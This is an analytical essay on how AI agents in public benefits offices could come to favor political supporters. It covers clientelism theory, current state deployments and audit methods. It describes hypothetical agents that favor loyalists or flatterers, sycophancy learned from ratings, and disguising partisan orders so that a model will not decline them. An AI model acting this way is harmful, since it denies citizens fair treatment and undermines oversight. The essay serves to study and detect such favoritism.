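# How AI-Mediated Public Services Could Develop Clientelist Favoritism

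## What clientelism is and where AI enters public services

Clientelism is the practice of giving or withholding public benefits according to a person's political support. The benefit may be a bag of rice, a public job, a hospital bed or a meeting with the right official. The support is usually a vote, but it can also be attendance at a rally or money for a campaign. Scholars have described the practice in nineteenth-century Britain and the United States, in postwar Italy, and in present-day Argentina and India, under both elected governments and autocrats. It is most common where people are poor, partly because a small favor is worth more to them.

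Governments have recently started to give AI systems some of the work that clerks and caseworkers do. An AI service agent is an AI system that answers citizens, assesses cases, sets priorities or acts on a public body's behalf. Clerks can favor loyal citizens, and such an agent might come to do the same, with or without orders. Clientelism needs to be defined carefully because several other practices look like it but call for different remedies.

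### Targeting and contingency

Clientelism has no generally accepted definition, but Hicken (2011), in a review of the political science literature titled *Clientelism*, found that all the definitions include contingency. The politician provides benefits because the client gives support, and vice versa. Hicken adds targeting, which means that the benefit goes to particular people or groups and the giver can withhold it from others. Graham, Larreguy and Querubín (2026), in a newer survey also titled *Clientelism*, keep both elements, defining the practice as "the exchange of votes or electoral participation for targeted material benefits". Trantidis, in another work titled *Clientelism*, expands what clients may offer to include public endorsements, party work, campaign money and favorable press coverage.

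Suppose a town's benefits office runs a food-assistance program and a small fund for emergency grants. Targeting alone is not evidence of clientelism, since food assistance is supposed to go to some people and not to others. Hicken distinguishes clientelism from ordinary politics by the question the giver in effect asks. Asking "Are you poor?" or "Do you live in my district?" is ordinary politics, while asking "Did you vote for me?" is clientelism.

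| Practice | What happens at the benefits office | What decides who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Clientelism | The director approves emergency grants for people who back the mayor and lets the others wait | Political support |
| Patronage | A job at the counter, or the contract for the office's software, goes to a supporter | Political support, with a public job or contract as the benefit |
| Vote buying | In election week a party worker stands at the door and trades grocery vouchers for votes | A promised vote |
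| Pork-barrel spending | The council sends extra vouchers to every household in the mayor's home district | Address |
| Programmatic distribution | Every household below a published income line receives food assistance | A public rule that the office really follows |
| Demographic bias | Clerks take longer over applications from an ethnic minority | Group membership |

These distinctions are less clear than they appear in the table. Hicken counts vote buying as clientelism only if the giver expects something in return and both sides expect to deal with each other again. A party that throws T-shirts to a crowd doesn't meet these conditions, and a party whose voters also take money from its rival probably doesn't either. Trantidis treats "patronage" and "clientelism" as synonyms, while some of the literature uses "patronage" only for public jobs.

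Groups as well as individuals can be clients. Hicken contrasts two cases from Southeast Asia. In Thailand, Thaksin Shinawatra aimed a cheap health scheme and a debt moratorium at poor rural voters, but qualified farmers in opposition districts could claim them too. In Singapore in the 1980s, the government began counting votes by ward, each roughly one apartment block, and the ruling party tied housing services to the results. Blocks that backed the opposition could expect to be upgraded last. Both policies targeted groups to win votes, but only Singapore's made the benefit depend on political support.

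When people audit an AI system, they most easily confuse clientelism with demographic bias. If clerks are slow with minority applicants because of demographic bias, joining the mayor's party does not get those applicants faster service, and opposition voters from the majority are still served promptly. But where a minority votes as a bloc, the two practices produce nearly the same pattern in the office's figures. To tell them apart, an auditor has to compare the mayor's supporters and opponents within the same demographic group.

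A harder disagreement is whether clientelism requires a bargain. Trantidis says it does, and so does not count the pasta, sugar and clothing that Italy's Christian Democrats once handed out in a small town before elections, unless there was some agreement with the recipients. Bardhan and Mookherjee (2016), in *Clientelistic Politics and Economic Development*, prefer a wider definition that also includes benefits which politicians calculate will induce people to repay them with votes. An AI agent that drifted into favoring the mayor's supporters without any deal would fall outside Trantidis's definition. It would still be giving benefits according to political support, and an applicant who lost a grant that way would lose just as much. A bargain could also form later, once people notice that supporters are favored.

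### Patrons, brokers and discretion

The patron, who is the mayor in the example, controls the benefit and wants support in return. The client is the applicant. They are usually connected by a broker, a local intermediary who knows the voters, hands out the benefits and checks whether recipients give the support expected of them. Hicken describes pyramids of these relationships, in which resources flow down, votes flow up, and the brokers are often local officials, landowners or respected business people. The patron must also decide whether to court core voters, who firmly support the party, or swing voters, who could go either way. Patrons are not always more powerful than their clients. Trantidis points out that a large donor or a media owner can be a client and still dictate terms to a minister.

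A clerk at the benefits office can serve as a broker, and an AI service agent would take the clerk's place. It would have the case file, the applicant's messages and perhaps records of years of earlier contacts. How it could use this information depends on its discretion, the part of a decision that the rules leave to the decision-maker.

Clientelism depends on discretion over who receives a benefit, and Bardhan and Mookherjee use this to distinguish it from pork-barrel programs. A pork-barrel program covers everyone who shares a publicly observable trait, such as location or occupation, and no official may pick among them. A clientelist benefit reaches a particular citizen because a political agent informally decided that it should. A 2025 brief by the anti-corruption group Transparency International lists limits on discretion among the remedies for clientelism.

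At the benefits office, staff have wide discretion over the emergency fund because they must judge what counts as an emergency. They also have some discretion over food assistance, even though an income limit determines who qualifies. They choose which file to open first, how much proof to demand, whether to believe an explanation for a missing payslip, and whom to investigate. They can also do a friend a favor by not investigating. Bardhan and Mookherjee note that clientelism gives politicians a reason to enforce rules weakly, so that they can enforce them selectively.

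This is also the best argument for bringing in software. A program that applies the same income line to everyone takes discretion away from the clerk at the counter, and the broker loses something to sell. But interpreting a free-text explanation requires judgment, so using a language model for that task brings discretion back, and whoever configures the model now holds the discretion that used to be spread across dozens of clerks.

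### What AI does in public services at the end of 2026

American states are buying AI mainly to catch errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which provides food assistance to roughly 36 million people. The federal government has historically paid the full cost of the benefits. *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (Lieb, 2026) reports that President Trump's tax and spending law will require most states with high payment error rates to pay a share from October 2027. According to *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026), most states with error rates of 6 percent or higher will owe 5, 10 or 15 percent of the benefits. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent, and 35 states could have to pay based on that year's figures.

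Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with rules-based indicators to look for inconsistencies before a caseworker approves a case. Blake reports that it made 17,500 reviews within three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, an average of less than $9 per review. Nevada spent about $1 million on a product from the software company SAS that scores possible errors by risk, so workers know which files to handle first. West Virginia has bought the same product and expects it to be fully running by early 2027. Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning with the same aim.

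Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that caseworkers still make every decision, but Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case that has nothing wrong with it. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the states' systems untested. Michigan's earlier MiDAS system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in two years. When the state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, it found no fraud in 93 percent of them.

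The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan asks for evidence that the tool works and objects to using AI in a setting with "incentives to deny the benefits in error", according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). The objection has a basis, because the main error rate counts overpayments and underpayments but not eligible people whom the state wrongly turns away, who are covered by a separate measure. A state could therefore lower its main error rate while eligible families go without. This is not clientelism, because the pressure falls on supporters and opponents alike. But it shows how an office's incentives could shape what a tool flags, and a politician could supply different incentives.

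Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes states using AI beyond SNAP, across their safety nets, to reduce caseloads, and reports advocates' warnings that there is little evidence of safeguards. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks claims for Universal Credit, a working-age benefit, for review. The department, too, says staff will make all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

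Ukraine has gone furthest toward an AI agent that completes requests for public services itself. Diia.AI, the assistant on the state's Diia portal, runs on Google's Gemini model and began by issuing income certificates to citizens who asked for them in the chat. In May 2026 it launched in the mobile app as an open beta. There, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), it issues residency certificates for adults and children, notifies people of traffic fines and gives them a payment link. The ministry says 3 million people used the app's agent in its first month, a figure repeated in EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026).

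None of these functions involves deciding who receives a benefit. Issuing a residency certificate requires almost no judgment, so fully automating it gives a would-be patron little room for favoritism. The plan to have the agent offer services unasked deserves more attention. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reports that the assistant gives guidance on more than 150 services and can suggest some based on a person's life situation. Eligibility rules don't cover whom an agent tells about a grant, which leaves a small amount of discretion.

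The British counterpart is at an earlier stage. Tarre (2026) reported in January, in *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK*, that Anthropic had won a government selection process to build an assistant for GOV.UK, the state's main website. The assistant will start with job seekers, giving them guidance on vacancies, training and available support. Use is optional, and the pilot was expected to start later in the year, according to Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool*. The assistant's role is advisory, but for a job seeker who never hears of a training scheme, the effect may be the same as being refused a place.

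So for now, only routine decisions are automatic, and people still formally decide who gets money. This gives applicants some protection, but less than it might seem, because a flag directs scrutiny to an applicant, who then faces delays and paperwork even if the caseworker eventually approves the application. Public services are also moving toward more autonomous systems. Roman Kyslyi, chief AI officer at Ukraine's digital ministry, writes in RBC-Ukraine's *Епоха AI-агентів* (2026) ("The age of AI agents") that the United Arab Emirates wants to move half of its federal sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years.

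### The surge of AI-written applications

Citizens also use AI, which gives offices another reason to automate. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched 12 countries for services where AI may have caused a surge in the number or complexity of requests. They used language models, with human checks, to find 2,288 candidate services. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made applying easier, demand had visibly changed, and officials or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. Eighty-four cases met all three criteria, nine of them in benefits and social protection.

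In 87 percent of the cases, people used AI only to produce legally sophisticated text with little effort, and they submitted it by hand. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attribute a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-written claims, and some letters ran past 4,000 pages. The study cannot establish that AI caused any particular surge, and some of the increases it tracks began before ChatGPT existed. Still, government officials pointed to AI in 58 of the 84 cases.

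In 21 cases governments responded to the surges by introducing AI tools of their own, mostly for one step of the process, such as detecting fake medical certificates. In 14 they added friction, such as fees, rate limits and blocked submissions. Schmitz and colleagues worry that friction shuts out poorer and less digitally literate people. The study does not cover favoritism, but friction could also feed clientelism, because someone can hand out exemptions from fees or compulsory appointments. Backlogs could do the same, because a person or an AI model has to decide the order of the queue.

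### Three routes to favoritism

Officials can instruct the agent to favor their supporters. At the benefits office, the mayor's staff could tell the system to put party members first or, more discreetly, could raise the risk scores of applicants from opposition neighborhoods. This is traditional clientelism carried out through an AI system, and it works even if the agent has no flaws, because the agent only has to follow instructions. Critics of Venezuela's benefit card have feared much the same from an ordinary database.

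The agent can also learn favoritism from data or feedback, without anyone asking for it. In a hypothetical example, one district is loyal to the mayor and another supports the opposition. Each has 1,000 food-assistance files, and 10 percent of the files in each contain an error. Reviewers open 300 files a year in the opposition district and find 30 errors, while in the loyal district they open 100 and find 10. A model that learns from these records and treats unopened files as error-free will estimate an error rate of 3 percent for the opposition district and 1 percent for the loyal one. It will then send reviewers back to the opposition district, where they will find more errors. Deleting party membership from the data does not help, because the address carries the same information.

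Feedback can have a similar effect. Developers commonly tune language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and a known side effect is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. A sycophantic model could still flatter everyone equally and decide every case by the rules, so sycophancy alone is not favoritism between citizens. It would become favoritism if the agent gave more help to people who were pleasant to it, or if officials gave higher ratings to decisions that pleased their friends.

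Finally, people can corrupt the information that the agent receives. Suppose the office accepts a letter from a neighborhood leader as proof of hardship, and the leader writes letters only for the mayor's supporters. An agent that applies the same standard to every letter will still produce a clientelist result, and testing the model alone won't reveal the problem. This kind of corruption is easier when text takes little effort to produce. Schmitz and colleagues collected cases that include AI-generated medical certificates for disability benefits in Brazil and organized mass challenges to voter rolls in the United States. A party that can challenge voters in bulk could just as easily submit large numbers of fraud tips against benefit claimants.

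### Loyalty and deference

An agent could respond to two easily confused kinds of signal. A loyalty signal is any information suggesting that a person supports or opposes those in power, such as a donation, a party card or a remark about the mayor. A deference signal is gratitude, praise or compliance shown to the authority or the agent, whatever the person's politics.

Suppose two applicants to the emergency fund have the same need. One belongs to the opposition, thanks the agent warmly and sends every document it asks for. The other belongs to the mayor's party, calls the agent useless and threatens to complain. An agent that rewards loyalty will favor the party member, while one that rewards deference will favor the opponent. Knowing which trait the agent rewards helps to locate the cause, because instructions from officials would more plausibly produce a loyalty effect, and training on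 user feedback a deference effect.

Rewarding deference may be a step toward clientelism, though it is not clientelism in the strict sense because the reward does not depend on a citizen's politics. Hicken observes that clientelism under autocrats makes citizens dependent on the regime and therefore politically subservient. Citizens who learn that they lose service if they complain about the office have learned some of the same subservience, even if no party was involved.

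### Whether it has happened

The published accounts of the systems described above include no case of an AI service agent developing clientelism on its own. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because the accounts cover errors, costs, access and surges in demand, and do not compare how the systems treat supporters and opponents of the government.

A convincing case would need more than a gap in approval rates. Supporters might receive more grants because more of them apply, which is self-selection, a difference that arises from who applies or accepts rather than from who is favored. A paired test, also called a correspondence audit, avoids this problem by sending the office requests that are identical except for one randomly assigned trait, such as a mention of party membership, and comparing the treatment. Where scores decide eligibility, a density test checks for an unnatural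 cluster of scores just on the eligible side of the threshold, a sign that someone has altered particular scores to make applicants eligible. Outsiders mostly can't submit the test cases that a paired test needs or see the scores that a density test needs.

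## Theory: how benefits are traded for support and what cheap monitoring changes

Under a secret ballot, a voter can accept a grant from the mayor and then vote for the opposition. The mayor can also promise a grant and fail to deliver it after the election. Political scientists call this the commitment problem because each side can break the deal and no court will enforce it. Theories of clientelism are largely attempts to explain why people make such deals anyway. They can show which conditions make favoritism worthwhile, though not how common it is, and AI could change several of those conditions.

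### The detection threshold

Stokes (2005) argues in *Perverse Accountability* that the trade of benefits for votes can last if the party and the voter expect to deal with each other indefinitely and the party can find out, at least roughly, how people vote. A voter who breaks the deal then risks losing all later benefits. A party organizer in Argentina told interviewers, "He's dead. He died, forever," when they asked how she treated someone she suspected of taking favors and voting for another party.

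Argentine parties had some ways to check how people voted. They printed their own ballots, and one organizer described handing them to voters in the taxi to the polls, which left no time for anyone to swap them. Their local workers also knew their neighbors. In a 2003 survey of 2,000 people in four provinces, 37 percent thought that party workers could find out how someone in the neighborhood had voted, although the ballot was officially secret. This belief can lead voters to keep their side of the deal even where it is wrong. An AI system that people only believed could detect their votes might therefore have much the same effect as one that could.

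A small example shows how likely detection must be for the deal to work. Suppose a voter prefers the opposition, and voting for the mayor would reduce her satisfaction by 4 units. She receives a benefit worth 10 units, which the mayor's office will take away if it catches her voting for the opposition. If she votes for the mayor, she ends up with 10 − 4 = 6. If she votes for the opposition, she keeps the benefit only if she isn't caught, so with a detection probability of p she can expect 10 × (1 − p). She does better by voting for the mayor when 6 > 10 × (1 − p), or when p is greater than 0.4.

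The threshold is the value of what she gives up by complying divided by the value of what she could lose. If the benefit were a bag of groceries worth 5, the mayor would need to catch 80 percent of defectors, but if it were a monthly payment worth 40, he would need to catch only 10 percent. A benefits office controls things that people need much more than groceries, so even quite poor monitoring could frighten them. It would frighten poor people most. Stokes estimated from Argentine survey data that a person with the lowest income, education and housing quality had a 13 percent chance of receiving a campaign gift and admitting that it influenced her vote, compared with 0.2 percent for a person at the top of all three scales.

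In Stokes's own model, the voter already has this election's reward when she votes, so she risks only later rewards. Let β, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to the next election relative to this one, which is higher if she expects the relationship to last. If p is the chance of detection, she complies when pβ / (1 − β + pβ) is at least the cost divided by the benefit, here 0.4. If β is 0.9, a detection chance of about 7 percent is enough. If β is 0.5, it takes about 67 percent, and if β is below 0.4, she will defect even if detection is certain. Better monitoring would therefore make the most difference for voters who give the next election a moderate weight. At a β of 0.5, raising the chance of detection from 50 to 70 percent would be enough to make her comply.

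### Core or swing voters

Stokes's model implies that a party should pay people who mildly oppose it. Loyal supporters will vote for the party with or without a gift, and firm opponents will give up the gift rather than vote for the party. But scholars have disagreed for decades about whether parties favor core or swing voters. In *Varieties of Clientelism*, Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter (2014) trace the dispute to two formal models from the 1980s. Cox and McCubbins predicted that parties would give gifts to core supporters, while Lindbeck and Weibull predicted that swing voters would receive them.

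Nichter (2008), in *Vote Buying or Turnout Buying?*, points out that a party can avoid the commitment problem by paying its own supporters to vote. The party then needs to know only who voted, not how they voted. Nichter finds that Stokes's Argentine data fit this explanation better than Stokes's own. In those data, people who liked the Peronists more than other parties were more likely to report receiving a gift, and the Peronists were by far the most active givers. It is uncertain which caused which, since a gift can also make people like the party.

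A party can do both, as Gans-Morse and colleagues show with an imaginary party that has $100 and 12 possible recipients, each with a different price. An opponent who switches is worth two votes, because the party gains one and its rival loses one. Someone who would otherwise have stayed at home is worth one vote, and so is an opponent paid not to vote. The party gains six votes if it spends everything on switchers, because it can afford three of them, but it gains eight if it buys the cheapest votes of every kind.

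In the formal model of Gans-Morse and colleagues, stricter ballot secrecy also leads parties to pay more people to turn out or stay home. An AI system that guessed votes accurately would weaken secrecy, so it should push parties back toward buying vote choices. It would add little to turnout buying, since parties can already see who turns up. Mild opponents would then face the most new pressure.

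The evidence so far mostly suggests that benefits go to core voters. Stokes reluctantly changed her mind on this in *Brokers, voters and clientelism* (Stokes, Dunning and colleagues, 2013), which repeatedly found that firm loyalists were the main beneficiaries. Its explanation is that party leaders and brokers follow different rules in handing out benefits, so who gains depends on which of them is in control. *The Machine Works*, a study of turnout buying, adds that paying supporters is probably cheaper than paying opponents and less likely to lead to prosecution.

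Brokers in Paraguayan villages seem to treat members of their own party differently from other voters. For *Brokering Votes with Information Spread via Social Networks*, Duarte, Finan and colleagues (2025) asked 32 brokers in ten villages about some 30 randomly chosen neighbors each. The brokers had approached or offered something to 75 percent of the neighbors registered with their own party and 38 percent of the rest. They picked people who tend to return favors, but only outside their own party. The researchers had measured this trait years earlier with an anonymous game played for money.

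Auditors of an AI agent could therefore miss favoritism if they only compare party members with everyone else. If the mayor's office is courting mild opponents, applicants with no declared party could do better than members, and the average gap between members and non-members might be close to zero. A paired test should include at least supporters, firm opponents and people with no declared party.

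### From gossip to prediction

There is surprisingly little direct evidence that parties check individual votes. One explanation, from the Paraguayan study, is that brokers work out beforehand who will keep the deal. The study's main measure, called hearing, is the expected number of times a piece of news about a villager reaches a given broker through family, friendship and lending ties. It counts every route the news could take and allows for news dying out along the way. Brokers were more likely to target people they could hear more about. One broker said that learning about voters is all about *ñe'embegue*, the Guaraní word for gossip.

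Duarte and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. The villagers' friendships were not randomly assigned, and the brokers reported their own vote buying. But several brokers described the same villagers, so the researchers could compare how different brokers treated the same person. This rules out the explanation that some people are just popular targets. In a plain-language summary, Duarte writes that monitoring "is replaced by inference, not force".

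A patron does not need to monitor a voter who returns favors. If breaking her word would make her feel worse by more than 4 units, the voter in the example will support the mayor even when the chance of detection is zero. A patron therefore has reason to look for grateful people. In a manuscript of the book on brokers, Stokes, Dunning and colleagues (2012) quote a boss of New York's old Tammany Hall machine, who helped families after fires because it was good politics: "The poor are the most grateful people in the world." An AI service agent with years of a citizen's messages on file would have plenty of evidence of how grateful that citizen is. Signals of deference have no political content, but they could help a patron decide whose support to buy.

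The agent could also have evidence about people's politics. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) draws on an Atlantic Council report to describe how governments can merge administrative databases into a loyalty index, although officials introduced each database for a different purpose. It lists traces that a state could search, such as the posts people have liked, the people they have called and the rallies their phones were near. Stokes found that campaign gifts were more common in small towns, perhaps because everybody there knows everybody's politics. With enough data, a state could know the politics of city residents just as well.

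Inferences can also be wrong, which weakens the incentive to comply. Suppose the mayor's office wrongly takes the benefit from a supporter with probability q. Supporting the mayor is now worth 10 × (1 − q) − 4, and a voter gains from it only when p − q is more than 0.4. The Paraguayan brokers judged the strength of a neighbor's party preference correctly 59 percent of the time. A system that classified both supporters and non-supporters correctly at that rate would have p at 0.59 and q at 0.41, and the difference of 0.18 is much too small. To exceed 0.4, the system would have to be right more than 70 percent of the time.

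Even a very accurate system may give voters no reason to change their votes. If it predicts a woman's politics from her age, address and occupation, the prediction stays the same however she votes, so p and q are equal for her. She may lose the benefit because of her presumed politics, but she cannot get it back by voting for the mayor. The system can influence her vote only if it responds to something she can change.

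### Displays of support

A recipient can most easily change her visible behavior, for example by praising the mayor online, putting up a poster or going to a rally. A system that uses these signals to allocate benefits rewards displays of support, whatever the officials who set it up intended, and people can fake them. If a friendly post causes an opponent 1 unit of embarrassment and protects a benefit worth 10, she will write the post and then vote as she likes, so the mayor gets a lot of praise but few additional votes.

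Once everyone writes such posts, the posts no longer distinguish supporters from opponents. A patron who still wants to tell them apart has to demand something harder that supporters would do to get the benefit but opponents would not, perhaps publicly denouncing an opposition neighbor. Competition for benefits could in this way lead to increasingly unpleasant demands, although no one has shown that AI systems cause this.

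What people fake depends on what the patron rewards or punishes. In Stokes's model the party gives nothing to loyal voters, so, as she notes, they have an incentive to "masquerade" as indifferent. Under a government that punishes dissent, opponents pretend to be content. Applicants could respond in the same way to an agent that had learned to favor flattery through sycophancy, even if no patron wanted it to. One warning sign is therefore visible without inspecting the agent. If more and more applications contain praise for the mayor that is unrelated to the claim, applicants probably believe that praise helps. They may be mistaken, but the belief is a reason to test the agent.

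### Better information and universal welfare

The patron discussed so far uses better information to decide whom to reward. Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* argues that dictators use it mainly to decide whom to arrest, and that public services for everyone else get worse as a result.

In Xu's theory, a ruler wants to prevent protests, which succeed only if radical opponents organize them and a larger number of moderates join. The ruler would like to arrest the radicals but doesn't know who they are, because people hide their views from a government that might punish them. The ruler can instead provide welfare and public services to everyone, which doesn't win over the radicals but keeps the moderates from joining them. As surveillance improves, finding and arresting radicals becomes cheaper than keeping everyone else content, so the ruler spends more on police and less on welfare. Xu limits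 the theory to stable dictatorships that don't depend on income from oil or similar sources.

Xu tested this in China, where the Ministry of Public Security began developing the Golden Shield Project in 1998. The project first linked population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. Xu compared counties in about 40 prefectures that had completed the first phase by 2005 with counties in the roughly 280 that finished later, using difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much spending changed in each group. Public security spending rose 11.6 percent more in the early counties. Two other methods gave smaller increases of 3.6 and 6.9 percent. Welfare spending rose by about 31 million yuan less per county in the early group, while education spending showed no clear difference.

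Xu studied the camera phase using 660 pilot counties. These had about 0.1 more political arrests a year than other counties. The overall average was 0.13, so arrests nearly doubled. The pilot counties also had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds, but the numbers of welfare centers and pupils hardly changed.

The police results are more convincing than the welfare results because arrests had followed nearly the same trend in both groups before the last wave of cameras arrived. The spending comparison covers only two years after the first phase, and Xu identified the early prefectures from awards that the ministry gave for good work, so those prefectures may have differed in other ways. Xu also counts lower grain and cotton output as a sign of reduced public goods, but farm output can fall for many reasons, such as a pilot county turning farmland into suburbs.

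Even if every estimate is right, they describe a move from welfare to policing, which is not clientelism. Xu argues that dictators rarely buy individual citizens because the cost grows with each person, the unequal treatment causes resentment, and a radical can take the money and protest anyway. The last reason is the commitment problem again. Xu cannot rule out that surveillance also led to individually targeted benefits. Repression and clientelism are also hard to separate when the punishment is the loss of a benefit or a public job, as it was for some Venezuelans who had signed a petition to remove Hugo Chávez.

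Martínez Pérez goes further than Xu in *Targeting Loyalty* and predicts that rulers with AI surveillance will turn universal welfare into targeted rewards. The study covers 65 autocracies from 2000 to 2023, combining Steve Feldstein's index of AI surveillance with ratings of welfare and clientelism from V-Dem, a research project that measures political systems. More surveillance is associated with less universal welfare, more clientelism and more political exclusion from public goods. The analysis uses fixed effects for regimes and years, so neither lasting differences between regimes nor worldwide trends can explain the result.

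Changes within a regime can still explain the link between surveillance and favoritism. A new leader who wants tighter control may buy cameras and reserve benefits for supporters in the same year, without one causing the other. Unrest could also prompt both, since autocracies tend to import surveillance technology when they face protests. Measurement is another problem. V-Dem relies heavily on experts' judgments, and experts who read about new surveillance may rate the government more harshly on everything else. Feldstein's index draws partly on media reports, which are better for some countries than others.

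A national correlation also doesn't show how the favoritism works. Face recognition at a railway station, for example, doesn't assess benefit claims. To show that surveillance data affected benefits, a researcher would need records from the benefits office and, ideally, the date officials gained access to political information, to compare decisions before and after. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) questions the wider assumption that AI helps autocracies more than democracies.

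### What happens without brokers

Clientelism has always been expensive, partly because of brokers. In Paraguay, brokers earned $50 to $100 a month for two to four months around an election, when farm work paid a little under $2 a day. They also received money and gifts to pass on, and did not have to account for what they spent because people don't sign receipts for bribes. Stokes and colleagues call brokers imperfect agents of their parties and present evidence that parties lose resources through brokers and go to great lengths to supervise them.

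Langston and Castro Cornejo think this view of brokers is too harsh. In *Why Do Clientelist Brokers Go Rogue?*, they use the case of Mexico to argue that brokers have strong reasons to build long relationships with their patrons, which makes them less likely to cheat. If they are right, a patron would save less by replacing brokers with AI, and would save the most where brokers are unreliable.

An AI service agent requires no wage and, once in place, can handle another thousand cases at little extra cost. It can send a payment directly to the citizen's account, so no broker can keep part of it. Whoever controls the system could still steal by inventing recipients and collecting their payments, but that would take fewer people and different skills.

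Brokers and clerks can also refuse an order because they find it shameful, fear prosecution, or have relatives in the opposition. A mayor who wants 50 clerks to delay the files of opposition supporters must persuade most of them and trust all of them to keep quiet. The mayor may need only one or two technicians to change an AI system's instructions. Some models might decline an openly partisan order, but a mayor could disguise it as a rule about neighborhoods or missing documents.

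AI's effect on secrecy is harder to judge. Fewer people know about the scheme, so fewer can expose it. But a technician could copy the exact instruction and a log of every decision it affected, while a clerk who talks to a journalist can usually describe only her own orders. Whether AI makes clientelism easier to hide depends on whether the office keeps such logs and whether anyone outside the mayor's control can read them. An office that stops keeping logs, or gives one official sole authority over the instructions, removes much of the protection that a large staff used to provide.

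Stokes and colleagues observe that party leaders have sometimes led the reform movements against political machines to get rid of brokers who cost them too much. A leader who can hand out favors cheaply through an AI system has less reason to support reform. If brokers are the reason that loyalists receive so much, a leader who controlled distribution directly might also give more to swing voters.

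Putting many services into one system brings a further danger. Bhattacharya, Kar and Nandi (2021), in *Asymmetric networks, clientelism and their impacts*, surveyed 3,454 households in 36 Indian villages about whom they relied on for work, loans, advice and access to officials. They defined a patron as a household that provided such help to at least 5 percent of the sampled households in its village without receiving any in return. Their clients got 31 percent more days of work from a public employment scheme than the average of about 14 days a year. Ties between equals had no significant effect on days of work.

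The survey can't fully establish cause, since patrons may pick clients who are keener to work. But Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that someone who provides several services has more bargaining power than someone who provides one. This applies directly to AI agents. A citizen who offends the only lender in the village may still find work elsewhere, but if one government AI agent handles her benefits, permits and school places, whoever controls that agent can threaten all three together. In the example, the value at risk might rise from 10 to 30, and the detection threshold would fall from 40 percent to about 13 percent.

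### How automation could protect citizens

The same arithmetic supports the opposite prediction. A threat works only if the mayor can carry it out. Suppose the rules guarantee the voter her payment, and the mayor's office can at most delay it. If she would lose 3 from the delay but 4 from voting against her preference, she will vote as she likes even when detection is certain. Automation may make it easier to learn how people vote, but it may also reduce what officials can take away, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

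Two Mexican payment cards illustrate this. Stokes and colleagues describe how the antipoverty program Progresa paid 2.5 million families using a formula set out in the federal budget. If their children went to school and had medical checkups, mothers in the poorest fifth of households received money in bank accounts and could withdraw it with a card. Random surveys confirmed that the recipients closely matched the criteria. At campaign events in 2011, a candidate for governor of the State of Mexico handed out more than two million similar cards, named La Efectiva ("the effective one"), which would pay out only if he won.

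So the technology was nearly the same, and the difference was who set the conditions for payment. An office that uses an AI service agent can easily publish a rule, but the distribution is programmatic only if the agent's decisions match it. An outsider can test this by applying the published criteria to a random sample of files and comparing the results with the agent's decisions, much as Mexico's surveys did. Emergency food aid in Argentina would often have failed such a test, because politicians had interfered with the recipient lists in 85 of the 127 municipalities that the researcher Weitz-Shapiro studied.

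AI could also free people from relying on brokers and patrons, who are useful partly because they know which form to fill in and which official to see. An assistant that explains this to everyone and helps write the application takes away a favor the broker could offer. This is perhaps the best reason to expect AI to weaken clientelism, because it works even if the mayor is dishonest, as long as citizens can use an assistant the mayor does not control. Duarte suggests stronger formal eligibility rules and limits on brokers' access to information about voters. For an AI agent, such limits would mean blocking its access to party registers, petitions and social media.

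Each prediction holds only under some conditions. Automation is likely to reduce favoritism where a clear rule decides most of the benefit and someone independent checks the results. Favoritism becomes more likely where officials keep wide discretion and can also see applicants' politics. A hospital waiting list that depends on judgments of urgency is more exposed to favoritism than a pension that depends on age, even if the same system administers both.

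### If states need their citizens less

All of these theories assume that rulers want something from citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers what happens if rulers no longer do. It argues that states serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work. If AI does most of the work, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits will have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. People could lose their influence without anyone seizing power, as governments and companies replace them with cheaper and better machines, one task after another.

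The argument gives more direct reason to expect such a state to neglect its citizens than to become clientelist. In Stokes's model, a party pays for a vote only if the vote is worth more to it than the payment, so a ruler who needs neither taxes nor votes has no reason to pay. But people who lose their economic importance can still vote, and their votes keep their value as long as elections decide who governs. Those votes would also be cheaper to buy, because citizens without wages would depend more on public benefits, and the more a benefit matters to someone, the smaller the chance of being caught that is enough to make her comply.

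The state would also have the money to buy support. Xu's theory excludes countries with oil or similar income, partly because ordinary dictatorships cannot afford to buy their citizens' support individually. A government with large revenues from AI might be able to, like an oil state. Clientelism therefore seems most likely in the transition, when the state no longer depends on people's work but still holds elections that the government could lose. After real elections end, it could continue among the smaller groups that a ruler still needed, such as soldiers or the engineers who run the AI systems.

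Kulveit and colleagues' argument remains largely untested, because no state yet gets most of its revenue from AI profits, and they do not offer it as a forecast of clientelism. In a benefits office's records, clientelism would appear as a gap between supporters and opponents, which a paired test can find. Neglect would make the service worse for everyone, so a paired test would miss it, and an auditor would have to compare waiting times and payments with those of earlier years.

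## Benefit records and natural experiments

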